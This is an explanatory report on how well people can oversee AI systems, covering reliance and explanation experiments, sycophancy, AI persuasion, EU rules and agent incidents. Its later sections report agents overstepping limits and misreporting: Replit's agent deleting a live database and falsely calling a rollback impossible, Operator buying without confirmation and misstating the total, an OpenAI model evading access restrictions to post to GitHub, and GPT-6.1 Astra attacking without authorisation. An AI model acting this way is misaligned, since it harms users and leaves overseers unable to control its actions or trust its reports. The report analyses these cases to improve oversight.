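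They also suggest that language models could sometimes stand in for the users, which would make experiments cheaper and easier to repeat. But a simulated user might understand an explanation that a person would not. Gemini, for example, responded to "lack" much as Gemma did, without any training on the new word.

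## Does communication lead people to trust a system the right amount?

A person can understand an explanation and still trust an answer she should have rejected. When a system highlights a cloudy patch on an X-ray, a radiologist may examine the patch herself or accept the diagnosis because it came with a reason. Researchers test whether communication helps by comparing what people do when a system is right with what they do when it is wrong.

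### How experiments measure reliance

People over-rely on a system when they accept its wrong advice, and under-rely on it when they reject its correct advice. The tendency to over-rely on automated output is called automation bias. The definition of appropriate reliance in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) requires people to tell correct advice from wrong advice and act accordingly.

Asking people how much they trust a system doesn't measure this. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that sets the claims in a language model's answers beside evidence from research papers. Its 26 participants reported less trust in the model than they did with an ordinary interface, but their reliance on it didn't change significantly. (With so few people, the study could have missed a modest change.)

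The share of good decisions can also be misleading. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people received advice from an AI that was right in 75% of trials, through interfaces that showed different amounts of information about it. The last row of the table below gives the calculated share of good decisions if people behaved the same way with a less accurate AI.

| | Plainer interface | Richer interface |
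|---|---|---|
| Accepted right advice | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Overrode wrong advice | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Responded appropriately, AI right 75% of the time | 61.8% | 66.9% |
| Responded appropriately, AI right 50% of the time | 55.8% | 56.4% |

The first two rows show that people with the richer interface accepted more of both the correct and the incorrect advice. They responded appropriately more often overall because most of the advice was correct. Someone who accepted all of it would have responded appropriately 75% of the time, more often than either group.

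Under-reliance was common in this experiment too. Across all the interfaces, people overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials, and about two thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) describes research in which people abandoned an algorithm after seeing it fail, even though it outperformed the human alternative. In other studies, people gave an algorithm's numerical predictions more weight than a person's. So people have no general tendency to trust machines too much or too little, and correcting one error can easily cause the other.

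Open-ended work needs a different method, because people rarely accept or reject a long answer as a whole. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) planted plausible false information in a chatbot's answers and checked how much of it reached people's finished work.

### What people think a model knows

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well users can tell how uncertain a model is. They recorded the probability that a model assigned to each of its answers, showed people the answer with the model's explanation, and asked them how likely the answer was to be right. The models, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, are now several generations old.

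On the discrimination scale, where 0.5 is chance, the models' own probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78, while people who read the models' explanations scored 0.59 to 0.60. The probabilities therefore indicated fairly well which answers were doubtful, but the models' ordinary explanations conveyed little of that information. People also overestimated the models' accuracy. The researchers had chosen questions evenly across levels of model confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time, and anyone who expected typical performance would have looked overconfident. The choice of questions can't explain why people were worse at discriminating, though, because they and the models judged the same ones.

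In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. Phrases like "I am not sure" lowered people's confidence, as they should. But longer explanations raised it without helping people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their score on this ability, called discrimination, was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the answer and a statement of confidence, a difference consistent with chance.

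Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a model whose wording matches the confidence implied by its probabilities, by keeping only the responses in which the two happened to match. People's estimates became better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but the participants' own final answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't become more accurate. Most participants had no specialist knowledge, and people can learn that an answer is doubtful without knowing a better one. The accountant with the flagged tax questions benefited because she could look them up.

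### Explanations and the effort of checking

Many researchers expected explanations to expose errors, because a wrong answer should come with a faulty reason. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* with 1,626 participants, who judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The researchers chose questions on which the AI and unaided people were about equally accurate, so that each had a chance to correct the other.

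On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw an explanation 88%. Researchers call it complementary performance when a team beats both the person and the AI working alone, as happened here. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's chosen answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Explanations written by a person were no better.

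The book reviews were an exception, where explanations improved accuracy by 5 percentage points when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot those mistakes without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that people became more sceptical after seeing a few obvious errors.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) that people decide whether to check advice by weighing the effort against the benefit. Suppose a system is wrong 20% of the time and the user loses 10 points for each mistake. Checking then saves 2 points on average if it catches every error. If the effort of checking is as bad as losing 3 points, it makes sense to accept the answer unchecked. An explanation that takes as long to check as the task itself won't change that, but one that reduces the effort to the equivalent of 1 point will.

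Participants in the study solved mazes with four possible exits, helped by an AI that suggested the right exit 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted, and when the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall. The highlighting did not change over-reliance in small and medium mazes, but reduced it in the largest ones, because tracing a route takes much less work than solving a big maze. People also over-relied less when the explanation was easier to follow or when they earned more for right answers.

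Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, generalise the point by arguing that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets someone verify the answer. (Weld also worked on the Bansal study.) They sorted 29 results from earlier studies. In the five where explanations made verification possible, people and AI together beat either alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three the AI's answer and confidence had been enough without the explanation. Fok and Weld classified results that were already published, so the pattern supports their theory but doesn't test it independently.

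In their account, an explanation's usefulness is separate from its faithfulness. A highlighted route helps a person check an exit even if the system found the exit another way. But a faithful list of the factors behind a prediction that a defendant will reoffend doesn't let a judge check the prediction. Such a list can still help developers find faults in the system, as the readable rules about asthma did.

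The mazes were a favourable case because every wrong answer came with a visibly broken route. A language model can explain a wrong answer without any step looking wrong, especially to someone who doesn't know the subject.

### People and AI as a team

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with an AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average.

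The relative skill of people and AI made a large difference to how well they did together. In experiments that shared a design, the AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying birds. People alone were right about 55% of the reviews and the team about 69%, so involving people lowered accuracy by 4 points. On the birds, people alone reached 81% and the team 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the system.

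Comparing the team with its better member is a strict standard, because an organisation may not know in advance which one is better. Nearly all the experiments had a person make the final decision after seeing the AI's advice, and other ways of dividing the work might do better. Teams did significantly better on tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, than on decisions, but there were too few of these tasks to show whether teams outperform their better member on them. If the pattern for decisions still holds, teams will fall short of the AI alone more often as systems overtake people at more tasks.

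### Experiments since 2025

Newer models give users much more to read by writing out their reasoning. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), researchers told participants that they had crucial information about personality fit that an AI lacked. People agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time without seeing its reasoning, 81.3% with a brief version and 81.7% with an extensive one. The AI may have been right in some of the additional cases where people agreed, but people deferred to it more when they saw its reasoning, even though they had a reason to think for themselves.

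In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high school graduates DeepSeek-R1's answers to problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Each participant saw four right answers and four wrong ones and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. The table shows the share of answers participants accepted. The second column is calculated from the published accuracy figures.

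| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only arguments on both sides help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their results support this less than they claim. The full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong ones by about 2, and people who saw it judged 60.4% of answers correctly, the same as those who saw both sides. With 25 people in each group, a difference of less than about 14 points between two groups could easily be chance. Arguments against an answer are promising but need a larger trial.

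Warnings have had mixed results. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises an experiment in which 400 people got a standing disclaimer, highlighting of words the model was unsure of, or advice that only implied its answer. Each reduced over-reliance in some settings, but people generally didn't get better at judging when to rely on the model. Another experiment it describes found that citing sources reduced over-reliance. But *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) refers to research in which citations raised trust even when they gave the answer little support.

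Chatbot users can often check an answer in seconds by searching for it. But *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes a study in which people researched products, and those using a search tool built on a language model tended to accept its first answer, even on hard tasks where that answer was often wrong. If people decide whether to check by weighing the effort against the benefit, a confident first answer may make checking look pointless before they have considered how easy it would be.

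### Learning from experience

People might learn how much to trust a system by using it for long enough. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*. Participants answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability and similar subjects, then discussed five of them with a chatbot. In the earlier conversations, the chatbot always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others.

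When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the helpful chatbot persuaded them 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without that feedback, the helpful chatbot persuaded them 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%, a difference the researchers don't treat as real. Participants tended to rely heavily on the chatbot from the start, and only evidence of its mistakes made them rely on it less. In the one experiment that compared chatbots with human advisers, people followed the chatbots 83% of the time and the humans 65%.

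The researchers chose questions that people find difficult; in a preliminary test, students answered only 47% correctly, slightly worse than guessing. The experiments show what happens when people can't judge an answer themselves, which is also when they are most likely to ask a chatbot. Regular users have far more than five conversations, but more conversations wouldn't help if users never found out which answers were wrong. The accountant's spot checks provide this feedback, and Jones and colleagues' results suggest that even four or five checks can change how much people rely on a system.

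### When a system agrees too easily

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to bend its answers towards the views of the person it is talking to. It is hard to notice because agreement is usually evidence that an answer is right. Suppose a user is 70% sure which of two answers is right, and asks an assistant that independently gets such questions right 80% of the time. If it agrees with her, she can be about 90% sure.

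Now suppose that whenever the assistant's answer would differ from hers, it switches to hers half the time. Its agreement should then raise her confidence only to about 78%, but if she doesn't know that it switches, her confidence will still rise to 90%. Its disagreement is as informative as before and should lower her confidence to 37% whether or not she knows this, but she will hear it half as often. Testing the assistant on questions where she has expressed no opinion won't reveal the problem. She would have to ask the same question in two separate conversations, stating opposite views, and see whether the answer changes. Asking before she gives her opinion avoids the problem.

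Training can make a model sycophantic if it rewards answers that users like. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. It attributed this partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Flattery may also help a system change someone's mind. When Jones and colleagues analysed the conversations in their study, it was the strategy most strongly associated with success, though persuaders may have found it easier to compliment people who were already giving way. People who scored high on a questionnaire about enjoying difficult thinking resisted persuasion best.

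### Persuasion

Persuasion experiments show how much a model can influence people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled people in four experiments with 6,923 participants. The models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which makes this the most up-to-date of the large experiments.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a human or AI persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with a model about something unrelated to politics. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for a top prize of £1,000.

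| Persuader | Shift in agreement, compared with control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The debaters improved by about 1 point, which could be chance, and the AI still beat them by 4.1 points. Its lead disappeared only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a debater.

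In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, those who had talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more on average, and those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave 6.6 pence more. The researchers describe the AI as more than three times as effective as the fundraisers. That ratio is imprecise because the fundraisers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, but the AI's lead of about 15 pence is well established.

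The advantage most likely comes from the amount of information the AI gave. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted version made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. The restriction also made people feel less understood and enjoy the conversation less, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the claims. But the finding is consistent with Steyvers and colleagues' result that participants were more confident when explanations were longer. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) also cites earlier work in which the amount of factual detail mattered more than tailoring a message to the individual, although another study found that tailoring helped considerably.

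Listeners could barely detect falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Listeners' sense of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, though the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also paid participants for the conversations, which typically lasted 14 minutes, and few people would talk to a political campaign for that long. They had instructed the models to persuade, so the results don't measure how much ordinary assistants sway their users. Political opinions also can't be checked against correct answers, but Jones and colleagues used questions that could be. People still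 followed false arguments, and chatbots were much more persuasive in conversation than when they only stated an answer.

### What European law asks of human overseers

The European Union's AI Act relies on people to catch the errors of high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess credit. Article 14 requires companies to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people responsible must be able to:

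- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias, which the article describes as a tendency to rely automatically or too much on the system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- stop the system safely.

For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

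These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the rules for high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

The experiments give little reason to think that knowing about automation bias prevents it. Disclaimers didn't reliably help people tell when to rely on a model, PaperTrail's users trusted the model less without clearly relying on it less, and people who knew that an AI lacked crucial information still agreed with it more once they saw its reasoning. Being able to override a system isn't enough either. Every participant in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* could do so, but with the richer interface they didn't override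 about 65% of the wrong advice. Adding a second overseer would cut the share of missed errors to about 42% if each overseer missed 65% independently, but it would help very little if the same convincing output misled them both.

Most participants in these experiments were students or people recruited online, whereas the Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. That may help, but Vaccaro and colleagues found that the type of participant made no significant difference to how well teams performed, and that people's skill relative to the system mattered much more. Overseers are therefore least likely to meet the article's demands where the system is better at the task than they are, which is also where organisations have most reason to use it.

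Companies could help overseers catch errors by making outputs quick to verify and by telling overseers how past cases turned out. Such feedback is harder to provide in some of the areas the Act covers. An employer never learns how a rejected applicant would have performed, so an overseer who approves a wrong rejection doesn't find out. Companies could still plant known errors among the system's real outputs and count how many the overseers catch. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

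## Which failures does communication catch, and which does it miss?

An overseer can't reverse a wrong output unless something shows her that it's wrong while there is still time. For communication to catch a failure, four conditions must hold in turn:

1. The system, or a record of what it does, contains a sign of the failure.
2. The sign reaches a person.
3. The person understands it.
4. The person can act before the harm becomes permanent.

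Losses at each stage compound. Suppose, with invented figures, that each stage succeeds 80% of the time when the earlier ones have succeeded. Of 100 failures, 80 leave a sign. Of those signs, 64 reach someone, who understands about 51 and acts in time on about 41. A company with these success rates would still fail to act in time on about 59 of the 100 failures.

Perfecting any one stage would raise the share of failures caught only to 51%, while bringing all four to 90% would raise it to 66%. The share can't exceed the rate of the weakest stage. If an agent clearly announces every deletion but its user can stop only one in ten, she will prevent at most 10% of the wrong deletions.

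A second way to alert a person to failures helps if it doesn't fail for the same reasons as the first. Two independent ways that each catch 41% of failures would together catch 65%. A system's stated confidence and its explanation are usually not independent, because the same flaw in training can distort both.

### A rule that people could read

The pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective met all four conditions, although it issued no warning. The sign was a visible rule, which the researchers read. They knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, and no hospital had yet used the model to choose which patients to treat as outpatients. The conference abstract *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* describes that choice as the model's purpose.

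The most accurate models in the project were neural networks, which nobody could read in this way. Rich Caruana (2017), a Microsoft researcher who worked on the project, argues in slides that if the rules contained the asthma pattern, the network had probably learned it too. The network would then have contained the warning sign without anyone seeing it. The team could have tried to remove that pattern, but Caruana asks what other bad patterns the network might have learned that were not in the rules. The researchers judged the networks too risky for real patients and instead used logistic regression, a simpler statistical method.

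A later readable model suggests he was right to worry. Caruana (2022) lists what it learned about pneumonia, including that a history of heart disease, chest pain or an obstructed airway lowers the risk. He considers the model correct for a health insurer, but thinks it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide treatment.

A reader can recognise this kind of mistake only if she knows what the model is for and knows enough medicine to find the rule odd. Most doctors would question a rule that asthma protects people with pneumonia, but they could miss a misleading rule about an obscure blood test.

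### What Replit's agent told its user

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reproduces messages from his screenshots. The agent had been told to make "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission", but it deleted a live database with records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

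SaaStr claims that the agent then tried to conceal the deletion, but the published messages only partly support this. Lemkin discovered the loss himself, but when he asked whether the agent had deleted the database without permission during a freeze, it answered yes, listed what it had destroyed, and rated the damage at 95 out of 100. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion in a post that NDTV reproduces.

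The agent also wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking". No log of its commands could confirm that explanation.

The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes a post in which Lemkin says Replit's agent called a rollback impossible and claimed to have destroyed every version of the database. The rollback worked. According to SaaStr, the agent had no access to Replit's documentation about backups, so the false claim may have been a confident guess rather than an attempt to deceive. SaaStr says the claim nearly prevented the recovery. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that, knowing what he knows now, he would have challenged the agent's report.

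Lemkin's complaints about the previous day are better evidence of concealment, though we have only his word for them. He wrote that the agent had covered up bugs with fake data and fake reports and misreported the result of a unit test, which checks one piece of code.

It is also unclear what Lemkin had forbidden eleven times. SaaStr says he gave eleven warnings in capital letters about the freeze. The Register quotes the same figure from a video in which he complained about a database of 4,000 invented people, so the warnings may have been about fake data. Either way, the freeze was only an instruction, and nothing in the software stopped the agent from making changes. Lemkin reported another violation within seconds of posting about the problem.

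There was no sign of this failure before the deletion. Lemkin could repair the damage afterwards only because of a backup that the agent had told him was gone.

Replit's response included both better communication and tighter restrictions. It gave the agent the documentation it had lacked and began work on a mode in which the agent can plan with users but can't change anything. It also separated the live database from the development database. SaaStr had never realised they were the same. The separation does the most to prevent a repeat, because it should protect the live data even if the agent ignores every instruction.

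### A purchase without a confirmation

Operator, an agent that OpenAI released in January 2025, could use websites on a person's behalf. In The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (2025), the journalist Geoffrey Fowler describes asking it to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. He logged in to grocery services for it, which also gave it access to the credit cards saved there. He walked away from his computer, and a few minutes later his credit card app alerted him to a purchase. Operator had bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including delivery, fees and a tip.

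The user had asked only for a search, so Operator may have misunderstood the goal. Asking him to confirm the purchase would have exposed the misunderstanding. OpenAI's standing instructions required Operator to get the user's final confirmation before submitting a purchase, according to a copy that a researcher obtained and Willison (2025) quotes in *ChatGPT Operator system prompt*.

OpenAI had also tested having Operator ask users for confirmation. According to the *Operator System Card* (2025), a version without safeguards made 13 errors on 100 realistic prompts. Five of these were irreversible or possibly severe, including a wrong item in a food order. The company estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from such mistakes by about 90%. On 607 tasks, Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that needed it.

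An agent that asks for confirmation 92% of the time will probably still skip a request for anyone who uses it regularly. If it takes 12 actions that need confirmation, and skips each request independently 8% of the time, there is a 63% chance that it skips at least one. OpenAI told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and that the company was examining why the agent "occasionally doesn't send confirmations".

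The weakness is that the agent itself had to ask for approval. If the browser software had held every payment until the user approved it, the agent's failure to ask wouldn't have mattered. A prepaid card with $10 on it would also have stopped this purchase, but it would have blocked some that Fowler wanted.

Operator reported the purchase in its own window, but gave the total as $19.68. Fowler suspects that Instacart's checkout page obscured some of the fees. The credit card alert reached him separately, so it didn't depend on what Operator had read from the page. It came too late to prevent the order, but soon enough for him to check for more purchases.

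### When a blocked agent keeps working

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an internal test of a model built to work alone for very long periods. The task came from a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI instructed the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the contest's instructions were to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour getting past restrictions meant to block outside access, then submitted its results to GitHub.

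The conflict between the two instructions could explain why the model was unsure where to post, and asking the user one question would have settled this. The conflict doesn't explain why the model continued after meeting a technical block. OpenAI says that earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met such restrictions. The user could then see that something needed her attention, although nobody had designed this as a warning. A more persistent model treats the block as another problem to solve and doesn't alert the user, so persistence can remove a sign that people relied on without realising it.

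The harm was small but couldn't be undone. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cite it.

On another task, the model wrote explicitly in both its reasoning and its comments to the user that it was getting around a security check. But OpenAI's controls mostly evaluated one action at a time, and each step could look acceptable by itself.

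OpenAI paused use of the model and built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can halt the session and alert the user. It also found that the model retained its instructions less well during long tasks, and trained it to retain them better. When OpenAI replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI rated the actions they missed as low severity.

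This is encouraging, but OpenAI gives no rates, replayed only a small set of situations, and graded the results itself. One of the low-severity misses included an unjustified attempt to enter other employees' computing environments, which may count as minor mainly because it failed.

### Limits a model understands and still crosses

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". Jain said the model also fell short in how it told users about the work it had done. In some tests, it didn't accurately disclose its actions.

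The two problems make each other worse. A user can tolerate an agent that sometimes exceeds its limits if its reports let her find and repair the damage, or one that reports poorly but never does anything she hasn't allowed. If an agent has both faults, she has to check everything against some other record.

The few details available come from an interview in *The Wall Street Journal*. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which weren't identified in the interview. Without the scores, outsiders can't tell how large the decline was.

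Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had also become better at completing complex tasks and less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before the work is done. Jain told the Journal that it is still difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. This fits the GitHub case, since a missing permission and a software fault can look much the same to an agent rewarded for finishing. OpenAI hasn't established that this caused the decline, and plans to investigate.

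Tests of the earlier GPT-6 Astra show more directly that a model can recognize a limit and still break it. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* describes simulated cybersecurity exercises run by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The model carried out an unauthorized attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Sometimes it reasoned that an action was outside the permitted scope but took it anyway because it judged the action harmless or not explicitly forbidden. In some tests it attacked even though its instructions prohibited everything not on a list.

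The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and the model may have behaved differently because it recognised a simulation. The 29.2% figure is therefore a poor guide to ordinary use. On AM-Bench's routine tasks, agents rarely broke a rule they were given. But stating a limit more clearly is unlikely to help much when a model has written that an action is out of scope and then takes it anyway.

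### What has to supplement communication

The table shows where communication most often breaks down for each kind of failure, and what else can catch the failure or limit the damage.

| Failure | Condition that usually breaks | What must supplement communication |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood goal | There is no sign, because the agent settles on one reading and doesn't ask | Tests with incomplete instructions, and software that holds costly actions for approval |
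| Learned shortcut | The sign doesn't reach anyone, because it lies in a network that people can't read | A readable model, or tests on cases where the shortcut gives a wrong answer |
| Unknown unknown | There is no sign, because confidence stays high | Spot checks against correct answers from outside the system |
| Instruction understood but not followed | The person can't act in time, because the agent acts before anyone reads its reasoning | Restricted permissions, and monitoring that can pause the agent |
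| False report | The person misunderstands what happened | Independent records, such as command logs, bank statements and tested backups |
| Harm faster than a person can respond | The person can't act in time, even with a clear warning | Caps, delays, automatic stops and actions that can be undone |

A real case can fit more than one row. The case of Fowler's eggs certainly involved a broken rule and a false total, and may also have involved a misunderstood goal.

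Even an accurate, immediate alert can fail to prevent harm when an agent acts faster than a person can respond. Suppose an agent starts deleting the wrong files at ten a second and its user is alerted at once. If she takes two minutes to respond, she loses 1,200 files. Software that stops the agent after every 20 deletions until she approves more would limit the loss to 20, even if she were asleep. The problem grows with the number of agents, and no person could follow a thousand or more as they worked. According to Eastern Eye, OpenAI disclosed that more than 1,000 agents were involved in an incident targeting Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

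Rabanser and colleagues distinguish between the frequency and the severity of violations, which helps in choosing between remedies. Confirmation requests mainly make harmful mistakes less frequent, while separating the live database from the development one, or capping deletions, mainly limits how bad those mistakes can be. Limiting severity matters more when a single failure could be ruinous. They point out that American aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. An agent that requests confirmation 92% of the time falls far short of that standard.

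These supplements have weaknesses too. Someone must decide in advance which actions to forbid, and people are no better at listing every dangerous action than at listing everything they want. Restrictions can also prevent useful work, since an agent with no access to a live database can't repair a fault in it. They can also fail technically, as OpenAI's did in the GitHub case. A company therefore needs a record that shows when a restriction has failed and that the agent can't edit.

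To catch a failure like the pneumonia model's, someone who knows the subject has to see what the model has learned, or test it on the decision it will inform. Permissions wouldn't have helped, because the model only predicted a patient's risk of dying, which was what its developers wanted it to do. More testing on data from the same hospitals wouldn't have helped either.

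## How far can people supervise a system they do not fully understand?

The researchers who caught the asthma rule had a model they could read, time to read it, and enough medical knowledge to find the rule odd. Supervisors often lack at least one of these. A system can produce more work than people have time to check, or work they aren't qualified to judge. It can also contain information that would change their verdict but isn't in anything they see. Limited time, limited expertise and missing information need different remedies. Hiring more reviewers, for example, doesn't help if none of them can tell a sound argument from a flawed one.

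### More work than people can read

At most software companies, colleagues review a change to shared code before it takes effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one mid-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told them to use AI to double their output of finished changes within a year. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 changes a month, up from 21.2, and the company labelled about 90% of changes as AI-written.

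The total number of changes grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The table shows the effect for every 100 changes the company used to handle. Its figures are calculated from the study's percentages, assuming they use the same baseline as the 3.1 figure.

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person | 89 | 211 |
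| Reviewed with a written comment from a person | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |
| Reviewed by an AI system | 19 | 260 |

People commented on more changes than before, so they hadn't stopped reading, but they couldn't keep up. The number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but approved twice as many as before without comment. The company's records don't show how carefully, if at all, reviewers read the changes they approved without comment.

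The company's data show no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that reversed an earlier one fell slightly, and in the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. He and his colleagues warn that these measures miss incidents, hidden defects and code that is hard to maintain. The measures also depend on people's attention, because someone has to notice a defect before anyone can reverse or fix it.

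Whether people review a code change seems to depend more on the volume of work than on whether AI wrote it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) studied 2,135 public code repositories belonging to AI developers and other organisations with AI projects. People typically reviewed AI-written changes less often than others, by 8.1 percentage points, but weighting the results by contributor removed the gap, which suggests that a few very productive contributors account for it. Among changes by the same developer in the same month, AI-written ones were no less likely to get a human review, and they took about 20% longer to go from first review to approval.

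*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports less reassuring results from the open-source projects it covers, where most changes people made with AI were closed without an explicit review. Contributors who owned little of the code got these changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. The pattern was reversed for changes people wrote without AI.

AI reviewers can take over some of the reading, but people then have to read the reviews. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a developer survey in which 89% of respondents checked whether AI comments on the changes they reviewed were valid, and a quarter used AI to decide which changes deserved their attention. The survey does not support the idea that AI review eliminates the problem of volume. An AI reviewer may also share the blind spots of the system that wrote the code, as Weld's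 second system might.

He and his colleagues advise companies to set targets for how much people review and how thoroughly, to decide in advance which changes can go through without human review, and to track which code nobody reads any more. Their company had unlimited AI budgets and an unusually strong push to use the tools, so most companies probably face a milder version of the problem for now.

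### Using experts to grade the supervisors

Extra time doesn't help a supervisor who can't recognise a wrong answer. To study such supervisors, researchers need tasks that are too hard for the supervisors but that someone else can grade. Ajeya Cotra proposed a design for this in 2021. It is known as sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of the non-experts who supervise it and that of the experts who grade the result.

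*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman et al., 2022) describes the procedure as two loops. In the inner loop, non-experts repeatedly try to get reliable work out of the model, using some technique and no expert help, and must also build justified confidence that they are succeeding. Experts then judge how well they did. In the outer loop, the researchers revise the technique and start again. A technique works to the extent that it closes the gap between what non-experts and experts get from the same model.

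As a first test, Bowman and colleagues asked people to answer difficult questions by talking to a language model. They report that this simple method worked "imperfectly but surprisingly well". *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the design to people who ask an AI to build software they couldn't write or check themselves. The paper focuses on whether the AI understood their requirements, because faults in the finished code could make this hard to judge.

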